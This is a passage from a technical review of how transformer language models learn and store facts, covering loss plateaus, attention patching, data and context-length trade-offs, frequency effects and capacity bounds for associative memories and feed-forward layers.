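|---|---|---|---|
| A relation | 1/4 | 8 | 0.077 |
| A subject | 1/16 | 4 | 0.029 |

In this example, a subject is more informative than a relation because it narrows the choice to four objects instead of eight. But it appears only a quarter as often, so its weights grow more slowly. Because the growth is exponential, by the time a relation's weights have grown by a factor of 100,000, a subject's have grown by a factor of only about 80.

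In general, relations grow faster than subjects by a factor of

$$\frac{S}{R}\sqrt{\frac{R-1}{D-1}}.$$

For 100,000 people, six relations and 300 objects per relation, the factor is more than 2,000. If $S$, $R$ and $D$ are all equal, the factor is one and there should be no relation-only stage.

In the run, all weights started at $10^{-5}$. The loss began at $\log 32$ (about 3.47), which is what guessing among all the objects gives. It then fell to $\log 8$ (about 2.08), which is what using the relation but not the subject gives, and stayed there for a while before falling to zero. A softmax head with frozen random embeddings also went through a stage in which it predicted objects of the right type but often the wrong ones.

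Theorem 6 does not cover this run, because it would require at least 128 subjects. Its proof also uses starting weights far smaller than those used in practice, roughly $e^{-10^{19}}$ for four relations with eight objects each. But the run and the growth rates suggest that relation-only guessing doesn't depend on such extreme conditions.

### Three phases in an eight-layer model

Zucchet and colleagues found much the same sequence in a more realistic model. They trained an eight-layer transformer with 44 million parameters, not counting embeddings, on invented biographies. Training went through three phases:

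1. In a very short first phase, the model learned how common each object is for each relation. Its loss reached the level of an ideal model that has no information about individual people.
2. The loss then stayed at that level, and the model produced almost no complete object correctly. This is the plateau.
3. Finally, the loss fell below that level as the model learned facts about particular people.

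The same phases appeared with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of weight decay, and in models with up to 400 million parameters. Wang and colleagues also saw a plateau in Pythia-160M, whether they trained it on one biography per person or several.

In the experiments of Zucchet and colleagues, the plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people. They measured where the model attends when it is about to produce the first token of an object. In the first phase, the model attended little to the person's name and more to the words of the template, which reveal the relation. During the plateau, the loss hardly changed, but attention to the name increased steadily.

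Another attention pattern formed much earlier, within a few hundred steps. In the first layer, the last token of a name attended strongly to the name's other tokens, which probably allows the model to combine them. Zucchet and colleagues suspect that this happened so early because they withhold certain templates for each person, so a name helps to predict which template comes next. The model could apparently combine a name's tokens long before it used names to recall facts.

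They explain the plateau by how errors travel through the network. When the model predicts the wrong birthplace, the error arises at the position just before the birthplace. Only through attention can it reach the name's position, where the model could store something about the person. While attention is mostly on the template, most of the error signal goes to the wrong tokens.

### Giving a new model trained attention

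If this explanation is right, a new model should learn faster when it is given attention patterns that another model has already learned. Zucchet and colleagues tested this with a method they call attention patching. They trained a reference model and saved checkpoints along the way. They then trained a new model from the same initial weights, but replaced its attention patterns in every layer with those that one of the checkpoints computed for the same text. The new model still had to learn everything else, including its feed-forward layers.

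The new model had no plateau when it used attention patterns from after the reference model's plateau. Patterns from earlier checkpoints helped less, and most of the improvement came from changes in the patterns during the reference model's plateau. This is the best evidence that useful attention forms before the model stores facts about individuals. During its plateau, the reference model could recall hardly any of these facts, but its attention patterns already made them easier for the new model to learn.

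The earliest trained patterns, from steps 500 and 1,000, were an exception. They were significantly worse than the patterns of an untrained model. An untrained model spreads its attention fairly evenly, so the name gets at least some of it. By step 500, the reference model had learned to focus on the template, which left less attention for the name because softmax attention weights sum to one.

Wang and colleagues' theory fits this exception quite well. If the columns of template words grow before those of names, and attention follows the columns, attention should move to the template first. But this is hard to reconcile with their assumption that attention barely changes while the scores settle.

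Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, obtained a similar result on an arithmetic task. Their one-layer model received 16 numbers and had to add each number to the one before it, modulo 17. Between steps 50 and 150, the loss barely fell, but the model increasingly attended to the right numbers. When they started training with attention weights that were already trained, this plateau disappeared. They also tried starting with a trained feed-forward layer or trained embeddings, but these made little difference. Multiplying the attention to the right numbers by ten shortened the plateau, and multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 lengthened it.

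This shows that attention can be the bottleneck in a transformer, but addition follows one rule for all inputs, so there is little to store. Storage could be a bigger obstacle when a model must learn thousands of unrelated facts. To test that, one could give a new model feed-forward layers trained on biographies of other people and see whether it still had a plateau.

Attention patching has limitations too. It replaces the patterns in all layers at once, so it can't show which layers' patterns matter. The patterns might also leak facts. A reference model that has already learned Anna's birthplace may attend slightly differently when it processes text about her, and the new model could use this difference to predict her birthplace. But leaks can't explain much of the gain from checkpoints within the plateau, because the reference model had learned few facts by then.

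### A saddle point or too few sightings

Zucchet and colleagues discuss two possible reasons for the plateau. One is that training gets stuck near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero even though the loss would fall in some directions. The other is that the model has been trained on too few biographies of each person. If one biography gives Anna's birthplace as Paris, the model needs more of her biographies to distinguish a fixed fact from a random choice.

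The one-layer model has such a saddle point. Suppose it guesses as well as it can from the relation alone, with attention and scores at zero for all subjects. Neither the attention nor the scores can change while the other is zero, but increasing both together would lower the loss. With small starting weights, training passes close to this point and takes a long time to move away.

Attention can pass through similar stages on other tasks. In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026), a model must infer the relation from two examples in the prompt. After the first stage of learning, it answers almost all straightforward prompts correctly, but only about half of the confusing ones.

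Zucchet and colleagues take the nearly proportional growth of the plateau as support for the second explanation, too few sightings. But the saddle point would produce the same growth. A subject's weights grow at a rate proportional to $p(s) = 1/S$, so with ten times as many subjects, they take ten times as long to leave the saddle. In the run with 16 subjects, the formula implies that a relation's weights reach a size of one after about 150 units of time and a subject's after about 390. With 160 subjects, a subject's weights would take about 3,900. These times come from gradient flow on the average over all facts, so a shortage of examples does not cause them. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) also measures plateaus under gradient flow, in a toy model that learns a regression task.

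A shortage of sightings can't fully explain the plateau either. Among 64,000 people, 3,000 randomly drawn biographies would contain about 70 repeat appearances, each matching the earlier biography on all six facts. A perfect learner would soon notice that a person's facts stay the same. From then on it would know everybody it had read about, and its loss would fall steadily as it read about more people. The sightings must therefore be too few for gradient descent in particular, which makes this explanation hard to separate from the first.

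The results of attention patching seem to favour the saddle-point explanation. With attention fixed, the one-layer model's loss is a convex function of the scores, so it has no saddle points. A subject's scores would reach size one after about 34 units of time instead of 390 if its attention weight were one from the start. If the number of sightings were the limit, borrowed attention should not help, because each person appears no more often during the new model's training than during the reference model's. The second explanation could still hold if the model needs the sightings mainly to learn that names matter, since borrowed attention provides this information.

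Neither argument fully applies to the eight-layer model. AdamW may weaken the link between how often a person appears and how fast the model learns about them. Zucchet and colleagues also found the three phases in a recurrent network, which has no attention. They argue that such a network faces the same problem, because it must also learn to carry information from the name to the place where the object belongs. Varying the batch size at a fixed learning rate could help distinguish the two explanations. Larger batches include more people per step but leave the average gradient unchanged, so they should shorten the plateau considerably only if the number of sightings limits learning.

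### Rough values, then attention, then precise values

The one-layer theory and the experiments differ partly because they involve different kinds of attention. In the theory, embeddings are orthogonal, so each subject has a separate attention weight, and learning to attend to "Anna" doesn't help the model attend to "Ben". A deeper model can learn from some people to attend to names in general, then use this skill for everyone else. This would also explain why Zucchet and colleagues found shorter plateaus when some people appeared more often than others. If attention is shared in this way, the model can nearly finish learning it before storing much about any particular person.

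According to the second update equation, a name can't gain attention while its scores are all zero. But softmax attention starts out fairly even, so each name gets a small share and its scores can start to move towards the right objects before attention changes. Im and colleagues found this order in early training. The resulting signal would be very weak for one person, but added up over thousands of people, it could be enough to shift attention towards names in general. Names would then receive much more of the error signal, and the model could store precise facts quickly.

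Storage may start first but remain rough until attention improves, which would reconcile most of the evidence. Wang and colleagues' assumption would then be reasonable for the words of a template, whose scores can settle in the first phase. It is much less plausible for names, because attention to names rises throughout the plateau, when the model still can't recall the facts.

Giving the scores a higher learning rate than attention, as Wang and colleagues do, does not by itself ensure that storage is learned first. If a token's score and attention weights both start near zero, they grow exponentially at the same rate, $\lambda_s\sqrt{\eta_Y\eta_Z}$, however different their learning rates are. The scores can settle while attention stays nearly fixed only if the token starts with a substantial amount of attention.

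The step from rough values to attention is the least certain part of this sequence. One could test it by checking whether the vectors at people's names already point weakly towards the right objects during the plateau, then removing this weak signal to see whether attention still shifts to the names. Such experiments need care, because *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) warns that freezing some parameters to force learning into stages can hide how values and attention develop together. Attention patching has a similar drawback, since the borrowed attention can't respond to anything the new model learns.

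## How much data and context length affect learning

A capacity theorem shows that suitable weights exist, and the convergence proof of Nichani and colleagues averages over every possible prompt. In practice, a model trains on a limited sample of texts in which irrelevant words surround each fact. Some of these words appear with the right object by chance, so the model must learn which word matters before it can store the fact cleanly. The number of examples this takes depends on text length and, less obviously, on model size.

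### Learning in three steps

In *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings*, Nuri Mert Vural and colleagues worked out how these factors interact in a one-layer transformer with frozen random embeddings. Their task has no relations. Each of $V$ tokens has its own label, so there are $V$ facts to store. Each context has $L$ random tokens, one of which is informative, and the model must output that token's label. Here $N$ is the number of training examples, not the number of facts.

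Since all the tokens are random, the model needs some sign of which one is informative. Vural and colleagues add a fixed marker vector $t$ to that token's key, much as an earlier layer might flag a person's name. The model then computes

$$a_i \propto \exp\left((e_{x_i} + \mathbf{1}[i = \ell]\, t)^\top q\right), \qquad h = \sum_{i=1}^{L} a_i\, e_{x_i}, \qquad \text{score}(y) = u_y^\top M h,$$

where $\ell$ is the marked position, $q$ is the query and $M$ is the value matrix. Both $q$ and $M$ start at zero and change in three steps:

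1. Every token gets the same attention, $1/L$. $M$ takes a small step and links each label to the average embedding of the contexts in which it was correct.
2. The query takes a large step. The marked token is the only one that reliably predicts the label, so $q$ moves towards $t$, but chance patterns in the sample also pull it in other directions.
3. $M$ takes a large step using the new attention weights. If these favour the marked token, $M$ now stores mostly correct pairs.

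Learning rough values first, then attention, then precise values would reconcile most of the evidence on attention and storage. Vural and colleagues impose this order, so their theorem can't show that ordinary training follows it, but it does show that rough values can contain enough information to train attention. Attention is also a shared skill in their setup, unlike in the orthogonal model of Nichani and colleagues, because the marker lets examples about any token help the model find all the others.

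### Signal and noise

Once attention picks out the marked token, storing the pairs is easy, so everything depends on the second step. According to Theorem 1, accuracy approaches 100% as $V$ grows if, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{V L^2}}_{\text{signal}} \;\gtrsim\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N\sqrt{L}\, d \min(d, L)}}_{\text{gradient noise}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N\sqrt{V d}\, \min(d, L)}}_{\text{mean bias}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N d \sqrt{m}}}_{\text{MLP noise}} .$$

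The last term applies only to models with a feed-forward layer, whose width is $m$ and whose first matrix stays random. The model also needs enough capacity ($d^2 \gtrsim V$ without a feed-forward layer, $md \gtrsim V$ with one). The sample must contain at least about $V \log V$ examples, so that every token is the informative one at least once.

The signal measures how strongly the second step moves the query towards the marker. Each token is informative in $1/V$ of the examples and gets $1/L$ of the attention in the first step, so $M$ stores the correct pair with strength $1/(VL)$. The same $1/L$ attention weight then scales down the query's gradient, so the signal is $1/(VL^2)$. Doubling the context length therefore cuts the signal to a quarter.

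Gradient noise arises because, in a finite sample, some irrelevant tokens occur unusually often with a particular label by chance. $M$ stores these false associations, and the query then moves towards those tokens. More examples make such coincidences rarer, and more dimensions reduce the overlap between embeddings.

The mean bias arises because random embeddings don't average exactly to zero. In a long context, the average embedding is close to the average over the whole vocabulary, so all contexts share a component. Some labels are more frequent in the sample by chance, and $M$ links the shared component to those labels. In the second step, attention shifts towards tokens whose embeddings happen to resemble the average.

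The feed-forward layer also adds noise. Averaging many random embeddings gives a vector close to zero, so in the first step each hidden unit produces nearly the same constant for every context. The $m$ random rows of the layer's first matrix then mostly cancel out, but they leave a remainder of relative size $1/\sqrt{m}$, which pulls the query in an arbitrary direction.

### The cost of long contexts

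Without a feed-forward layer, the mean bias is the bottleneck. Solving the condition for the number of parameters in $M$ gives

$$d^2 \gtrsim \max\left\{V,\; \frac{V^{2/3} L^{8/3}}{N^{4/3}}\right\}.$$

Suppose that contexts are as long as the vocabulary is large ($L = V$) and that the sample is as small as possible ($N$ close to $V$). The exponents then add up to $2/3 + 8/3 - 4/3 = 2$, so the model needs about $V^2$ parameters to learn $V$ facts. It therefore needs about as many dimensions as there are tokens in the vocabulary, which is what orthogonal embeddings would require, so superposition saves nothing in this case. With $N = V^{1.5}$ examples, the requirement falls to about $V^{4/3}$ parameters. For a vocabulary of 1,000 and ignoring constants, the model would need about a million parameters with 7,000 examples and about 10,000 parameters with 32,000 examples.

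Vural and colleagues ran the three steps for many values of $V$ and $d$ and estimated the exponents from the results:

| Context length | Training examples | Parameters, theory | Parameters, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| $V$ | $V \log V$ | $V^2$ | $V^{2.02}$ |
| $V$ | $V^{1.5}$ | $V^{1.33}$ | $V^{1.42}$ |

The agreement is good, although the theorem strictly covers only contexts that grow more slowly than the vocabulary, which just excludes $L = V$. A bigger caveat is that the exponents were fitted to the smallest $d$ that gave an accuracy of 10% to 15%, so they describe when a model begins to learn, while the theorem concerns nearly perfect recall.

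For shorter contexts, with $L$ below about $V^{5/8}$, the formula implies that a sample close to $V \log V$ is enough for learning at full capacity. Consistent with this, the number of parameters grew only in proportion to $V$ in the experiments with $L = V^{0.5}$. The capacity experiments of Nichani and colleagues used 32-token prompts and generated new ones throughout training, so they would hardly have shown how long contexts and small samples hinder learning.

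A feed-forward layer makes learning more sensitive to context length. If its width is $m = d^2$ and the sample is close to $V \log V$, the condition on the MLP noise becomes $md \gtrsim L^3$. With $L = V^{0.5}$, the model needs about $V^{1.5}$ parameters, compared with $V$ for attention alone. Experiments with feed-forward layers followed the predicted scaling, and increasing the sample to $V^{1.5}$ reduced the number of parameters needed to about $V$. A wider layer ($m = d^3$) allowed a smaller embedding dimension but increased the total number of parameters. A feed-forward layer can let a model of a given $d$ store more while making it harder to learn from few examples. Part of this effect may come from the three-step procedure and the frozen first matrix.

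### Longer training and other algorithms

The $V^2$ figure describes the start of training and isn't a permanent limit. Vural and colleagues also trained the attention-only model, with an added normalisation step, using Adam for 16 passes through the data. With $L$ close to $V$ and about $V \log V$ examples, the exponent was near the predicted value after the first pass, but further passes brought it close to the optimum of one. This is plausible because once attention slightly favours the marked token, the next update of $M$ stores cleaner pairs, which improves attention further.

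Larger samples and shorter contexts still helped at every stage of these runs, and smaller batches seemed to help too. So longer training changes the exponents but not the general trade-off between data, dimensions and context length.

They also prove a lower bound for any method that receives only noisy averages of each context's embeddings and of the products of their entries. Such a method fails if $N$ is below about $V \min\{1, L/d^2\}$. As in Theorem 1, a larger $d$ can make up for a smaller $N$. But the bound never exceeds about $V$ examples, and any learner needs that many for most of the labels to appear in its data. The bound therefore leaves open whether a better algorithm could avoid needing extra examples when contexts are long.

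Vural and colleagues suggest that subtracting the average embedding from every token might reduce the mean bias. If this removed the bias entirely, gradient noise would be the next bottleneck, and by the formula the model would need about $V^{1.5}$ parameters instead of $V^2$ for long contexts and the smallest sample. Training could also begin with shorter or less noisy texts, which they compare to how developers train language models mostly on short texts before extending them to long ones.

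### Common and rare people

Vural and colleagues assume in their theory that all tokens are equally frequent, but real text mentions a few people very often and most people rarely. Zucchet and colleagues studied the effect of this imbalance in their biography experiments by making the $i$-th most common person appear with a frequency proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$. Everybody appears equally often when $\alpha = 0$, while $\alpha = 1$ gives Zipf's law, a pattern also seen in word counts.

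The plateau before the model learned facts about individuals was shortest with $\alpha$ between 0.6 and 0.8, whatever the number of people. With 64,000 people and $\alpha = 0.7$, the most common 10% of people account for about half of all biographies, and the rarest person appears about 30% as often as in a uniform distribution. With $\alpha = 1$, the rarest person appears only 9% as often as in a uniform distribution. Zucchet and colleagues think that a stronger imbalance lengthens the plateau again because the model overfits to the most common people.

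After the plateau, imbalance becomes a drawback because the model is slowest to learn facts about people who appear rarely, and they make up most of the population. In one run, 8,000 of 128,000 people appeared eight times as often as the rest. The model eventually recalled facts about these 8,000 correctly but reached only about 50% accuracy for the others. The plateau takes up a larger part of training when there are more people or fewer training steps, so the best $\alpha$ for final recall was higher in those cases.

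A changing distribution can combine the advantages of both. Zucchet and colleagues first trained the model on a subset of the people and then on everyone equally. This "warm-up" gave better final recall than a fixed distribution, especially when there were many people. With 128,000 people, the model reached 94.92% accuracy after 16,000 steps, or about 16 biographies per person.

To check whether the model could have done as well by concentrating on fewer people, the researchers trained another model on only 83,000 people throughout. It recalled 97.72% of the facts about those people, which is only 63.26% of the facts about the full population. The warm-up must therefore have made the remaining people easier to learn. This is good evidence that attention learned from some people transfers to others, although most of these results come from a single run per setting.

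The signal term of Vural and colleagues also suggests that unequal token frequencies can speed up learning. Repeating the first two steps with unequal frequencies $p(s)$ replaces the factor $1/V$ in the signal with $\sum_s p(s)^2$. For 64,000 tokens and $\alpha = 0.7$, this sum is about 25 times as large as with equal frequencies. Common tokens can thus provide most of the signal that trains attention for all tokens. But unequal frequencies also increase the mean bias, so learning may not be faster overall.

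### Frequency and size in pretrained models

Researchers rarely know how often a pretrained model has seen a fact, but they can control the exposure during training. In *How do large language models acquire factual knowledge during pretraining?* (2024), Chang, Park and colleagues did this by slightly altering the training data of a large language model. Zucchet and colleagues summarise the main finding as follows: each encounter with a fact raised its probability a little, and the gain then gradually faded. If so, a fact that appears too rarely may never become probable enough for the model to recall.

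More recent studies estimate frequency from outside sources. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. They scored each reference by whether it existed, how accurate its details were and how relevant it was. They used the number of scholarly works on each topic, which ranged from 32 to about 1.2 million, as a proxy for its frequency in the training data.

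For 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, they fitted the formula

$$\text{quality} = \sigma\left(\alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma\right), \qquad \alpha = 1.48, \quad \beta = 0.46,$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters, $S$ the number of works and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which rises from zero to one in an S-shape. Model size alone explained 42% of the variance, and the number of works explained another 18%. According to the fit, ten times as many parameters improve recall as much as roughly 1,600 times as many works on the topic. Part of that large effect probably belongs to the training data, because the quality of the data and the size of models tend to rise together from one generation to the next.

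Larger models also recalled more obscure papers. The median correctly recalled paper had 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for the 405B version. Smith and colleagues explain these patterns with a signal that grows with a fact's frequency and interference that shrinks with model size, much as in a matrix memory. Their formula also resembles the trade-off between data and dimensions in Theorem 1, because a sum of logarithms corresponds to a product of powers. But they chose the S-shaped curve as a convenient fit and did not derive it from a theory of training. Almost any account would also predict better recall from larger models and for more frequent facts.

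*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 models on six relations, including capitals, book authors and company founders. When the prompt only asked for the fact, accuracy rose with model size in every family, from 13% for Pythia-160M to 53% for Pythia-12B, and from 28% for Qwen3-0.6B-Base to 64% for Qwen3-14B-Base. Qwen3's training data contained 36 trillion tokens, 120 times as many as Pythia's, but the families differ in too many other ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of data.

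Their results on frequency come from a different test. They put a false statement into the prompt, such as that London is the capital of Poland, and then asked for Poland's capital. They checked whether models gave the true answer more often for countries with more common names:

| Model | True answers, rarest tenth of countries | True answers, most common tenth | Rank correlation with frequency |
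|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 10.9% | 74.5% | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-Base-0.6B | 3.1% | 43.3% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-Base-4B | 2.0% | 65.9% | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-Base-14B | 25.3% | 24.0% | −0.02 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.4% | 0.3% | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.4% | 9.3% | 0.07 |

Frequency has a strong effect in most Pythia models and the smaller Qwen3-Base models but none in the largest Qwen3 models. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that a model trained on far more text may store even rare facts so well that frequency stops mattering. They note another possible explanation, that general word frequencies don't match Qwen3's training data.

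A simpler explanation for Qwen3-14B is that it almost always repeated the false statement, whatever the country, so frequency could have little effect. When the question began with "Of course", it gave the true capital 95% of the time, so it had clearly stored most capitals. This test measures whether a model answers from memory rather than from the prompt, which is only indirectly related to how well it has learned a fact.

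The references provide some support for the idea that frequency matters less once a model has learned most of the facts in a test. The number of works on a topic was positively correlated with recall in 37 of the 38 models, but the correlation was almost zero (0.02) for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had the highest average quality. Even so, this model scored 0.90 on climate change and only 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, the topic with 32 works.

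The theories of training largely predict that a model learns frequent facts more easily, and all these correlations agree with that prediction. They don't test the trade-off of Vural and colleagues, because that would require varying the number of examples, the embedding dimension and the context length separately. They also don't show whether uneven frequencies shorten a plateau, because each model was measured only at the end of its training.

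### Recall during the training of OLMo-7B

Checkpoints saved during training show when a model learns facts, as well as how many it knows at the end. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) followed OLMo-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, from 20 billion to 838 billion training tokens and compared these checkpoints with the final model. For 160 well-known facts, such as the capital of Canada and the director of *The Godfather*, they checked whether the model ranked the first token of the answer highest.

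Accuracy on a group of mostly places, plus some languages and sports, reached 80% after about 104 billion tokens. Accuracy on names of people reached 80% after about 293 billion. By around that point, the right name was usually among the model's ten most probable answers even when it wasn't ranked first. Hakimi and colleagues think names take longer because the training data contains many more prominent people than prominent places, so the model has more candidates to distinguish.

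This fits the idea that a model first narrows down the answer and then identifies it, but it is weak evidence for relation-only guessing, since having the right name among ten candidates already requires some knowledge of the subject. Frequency could also explain the difference between the two groups, because the comparison doesn't control for how often each fact occurred. The checkpoints are also about 20 billion tokens apart, so a short plateau could easily go unnoticed.

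Hakimi and colleagues also traced which attention heads contributed to the model's predictions. The number of active heads rose from 113 to 423 out of 1,024, and heads that contributed only to particular answers changed the most. Even between the checkpoint at 838 billion tokens and the final model, the sets of these answer-specific heads had an overlap of only 0.2, where 1 means identical sets. Attention therefore seems to keep reorganising long after the model can recall most of these facts. In Zucchet and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, useful attention patterns formed mainly during the plateau. The two findings are compatible because a head's contribution can change along with the rest of the network even if the head still attends to the same words.

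None of these studies tests the effect of context length. Researchers could test it by training models on the same invented facts with different amounts of irrelevant text around them, while keeping the number of examples per fact constant. If the theory also holds for deeper models, longer texts should delay recall, and a larger embedding dimension or more examples should reduce the delay.

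## How many facts a model of a given size can hold

A model's parameters consist of a finite number of bits, which limits how many random facts it can hold, however well it trains. This limit holds under all three accounts of storage because it doesn't depend on how the model uses its bits. It is harder to determine how close a transformer can get to the limit.

### The counting argument

Suppose that each of $N$ inputs has one of $M$ outputs, drawn at random. There are then $M^N$ possible tables of facts. A model with $B$ bits can take only $2^B$ forms, and each form gives one table of answers. To be able to store any table without error, the model needs

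$$2^B \ge M^N, \qquad \text{or} \qquad B \ge N \log_2 M.$$

A model with ten bits fewer than it needs to represent every possible table of facts can correctly store at most one in 1,024 of those tables. A better architecture can change which tables the model can store, but it can't raise this limit.

Theorem 7 of Nichani and colleagues extends the argument to models that know only some of the facts. Let $p(x)$ be the frequency of input $x$, with the most frequent input first. The expected loss is then at least

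$$\log M \cdot \sum_{x \,\ge\, \lceil B/\log M \rceil} p(x).$$

This bound is roughly the loss of a model that stores as many of the most frequent facts as will fit and guesses evenly among all outputs for the rest. If frequency falls as $x^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha > 1$, the bound falls in proportion to $B^{1-\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 2$, for example, doubling the number of bits halves the bound.

Theorem 8 applies the argument to triples. There are $S$ subjects and $R$ relations, and each relation has its own $D$ objects from a vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$. If the vocabulary is large enough and there are enough subjects per object, zero loss requires

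$$B \ge SR\log D + (1-c)\,RD\log\frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{D}$$

for some constant $c$ between 0 and 1. The first term pays for recording which object each subject has, and the second for learning which objects belong to each relation. With 100,000 people, six relations, 300 objects per relation and a vocabulary of 50,000, the first term is about 4.9 million bits and the second at most 13,000. Nearly all the space goes to facts about individuals.

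The bound applies to the total number of bits in a model's parameters, not the number of parameters. Some networks can memorise $N$ labels with only about $\sqrt{N}$ parameters, but Nichani and colleagues note that each parameter then needs about $\sqrt{N}$ bits, so the total is still about $N$ bits.

The bound also applies to the average over random tables. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that a designer who knew the table in advance could build the answers into the architecture, and the model would then need no parameters. Real facts have regularities, so they take fewer bits to store than random ones.

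### Whether learned embeddings escape the bound

Nichani and colleagues leave the embeddings out of $B$, which is reasonable because frozen random embeddings contain no information about the facts. Learned embeddings can contain such information, so their bits must be included in $B$.

One experiment by Ravfogel and colleagues, with 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, shows what this means in numbers. Each relation is a random bijection, and there are $4{,}096!$ of those, so the facts contain

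$$16 \log_2(4{,}096!) \approx 692{,}000 \text{ bits},$$

or about 10.6 bits per fact. The model recalled all of them with 128 dimensions. Its table of subject embeddings then has $4{,}096 \times 128 = 524{,}288$ numbers, so each number needs to hold only about 1.3 bits of the facts. Computers typically use 16 or 32 bits for each number, so the table has plenty of room and there is no conflict with the bound.

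The feed-forward layer can be much smaller when the embeddings are trained. With 128 dimensions, this layer has only 131,072 weights, and it would have to store more than five bits in each to hold the facts by itself. With frozen embeddings, 256 dimensions were too few but 512 were enough, which gives a feed-forward layer of about 2.1 million weights, 16 times as many.

Total storage stays above the bound. The selector construction in the proof gives each subject 1,152 entries of $\pm 1$, or 4.7 million bits for all subjects, almost seven times what the facts contain. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the total parameter count as similar to that of an associative memory. In their experiments, the learned model had fewer trained parameters overall, about 1.2 million compared with more than 4 million, including the output vectors but not attention. Both totals are far above the minimum, so this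 is a difference in efficiency.

Learned embeddings therefore save computation, because a model uses every feed-forward weight for each token but reads only one row of the embedding table. Ravfogel and colleagues link this advantage to recent architectures that add embedding tables to every layer.

### The exact capacity of one matrix

The bound shows how much space the facts need at a minimum, but a particular kind of network may need more. For a single matrix with frozen random embeddings, the exact answer is now known. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, proved that when each of $p$ inputs has its own output, a $d \times d$ matrix can recall all the pairs if

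$$\frac{p \ln p}{d^2} < \frac{1}{2},$$

and that no matrix can do so above this threshold. The result holds with high probability as $p$ and $d$ grow. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* derived the same number independently, using methods from statistical physics on a simpler problem in which every input has its own set of competing outputs.

The threshold follows from a rough calculation. When scores are scaled so that the correct one is 1, the wrong scores have a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{p}/d$. The highest of $p$ wrong scores is about $\sqrt{2 \ln p}$ times this standard deviation, so it reaches the correct score when $d^2 = 2p\ln p$.

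The outer-product memory, which simply adds up all the pairs, needs $d^2$ to be about $8p \ln p$. Its correct scores fluctuate as much as its wrong ones. Among $p$ inputs, some correct score will fall about $\sqrt{2\ln p}$ spreads below 1, while its strongest competitor rises equally far above zero. To keep them apart, the matrix needs

$$1 > 2\sqrt{2\ln p}\,\frac{\sqrt{p}}{d}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad d^2 > 8p\ln p.$$

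The best matrix avoids this waste by making the correct scores nearly equal and placing them just above the highest wrong score, so it can store about four times as many pairs. Barnfield and colleagues achieve this by using an outer-product sum on most of the dimensions and reserving a few to fix the pairs that the sum gets wrong or nearly wrong.

For $d = 128$, the formulas give about 1,160 pairs for the best matrix and 350 for the plain sum. Trained matrices of this size store more pairs than the formula predicts, because the threshold approaches its limiting value very slowly. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a correction that lowers the required $d^2$ by $3p \ln\ln p$, which would raise the estimate for the best matrix to about 1,800 pairs.

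The result is more modest when measured in bits. The pairs contain about $p \log_2 p$ bits, so at the threshold each entry of the matrix holds $1/(2\ln 2)$, or about 0.72 bits, compared with 0.18 for the plain sum.

Restricting a matrix's rank reduces its capacity surprisingly little. A matrix of rank $d/4$ is the product of two thin matrices that together contain half as many numbers as a full matrix, yet it can store about 62% as many pairs, according to *Factual recall in linear associative memories*. The proof that it can't store more covers only the simpler problem with separate competitors.

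A matrix can also store more pairs if the correct output only has to rank near the top. With $d = 2{,}048$, it can recall about 174,000 pairs exactly. The theory of Barnfield and colleagues implies that it can store about 518,000 if the correct output only has to be in the top 1% for nearly every input. But that top 1% would still contain about 5,000 candidates, which later layers would have to narrow down.

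### Feed-forward layers built by hand

No such exact threshold is known yet for a feed-forward layer, but the known constructions have become much more efficient. According to Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, the construction in Nichani and colleagues' proof uses $F \log^{12} F$ parameters to store $F$ facts with separate outputs, whereas the counting argument requires only about $F \log F$ if each parameter has a fixed number of bits.

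Their own construction closes this gap when the output vectors are well separated. It uses a gated layer, a design common in current language models:

$$\text{FF}(x) = V^\top\big(\sigma(Gx) \odot Ax\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The construction works in three steps:

1. Choose $G$ at random. For any given input, $\sigma(Gx)$ is then a known vector, so the output depends linearly on $A$.
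2. Choose $A$ so that the layer gives every input a short code for its object. Making one entry of the code correct for all $F$ inputs means solving $F$ linear equations, which takes about $F$ adjustable weights. A code needs around $\log F$ entries, so the total is about $F \log F$.
3. Expand the code into $d$ dimensions with a random matrix, which forms part of $V$. If the code is long enough, the correct object still gets the highest score.

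The codes closely resemble those in the selector construction. Ravfogel and colleagues store a code of length about $\log N$ for each fact in the embeddings, while Dugan and colleagues make the feed-forward weights produce that code. With $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, both constructions need on the order of $NR\log N$ numbers.

If the output vectors are clustered, the codes have to be longer. Dugan and colleagues measure this with the largest margin by which suitable output vectors can separate every object from its competitors. This margin also predicted how large a layer gradient descent needed, with an $R^2$ above 0.97, so it probably reflects the difficulty of the task and not just their construction.

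The construction still needed about 20 times as many parameters as layers trained by gradient descent to store the same facts. When Dugan and colleagues kept the construction's division into codes and expansion but trained both parts, the gap shrank to a factor of about four.

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, found a simpler construction. They drop $\sigma$, choose both $A$ and $G$ at random and store the facts in the output matrix as a sum of outer products:

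$$V^\top = \sum_{i=1}^{F} u_{f(i)}\,\varphi(e_i)^\top, \qquad \varphi(x) = Ax \odot Gx.$$

This approximates the memory with a power $k = 2$, in which false matches count by their squares. With random embeddings, the smallest margin between a correct and a wrong score is at least

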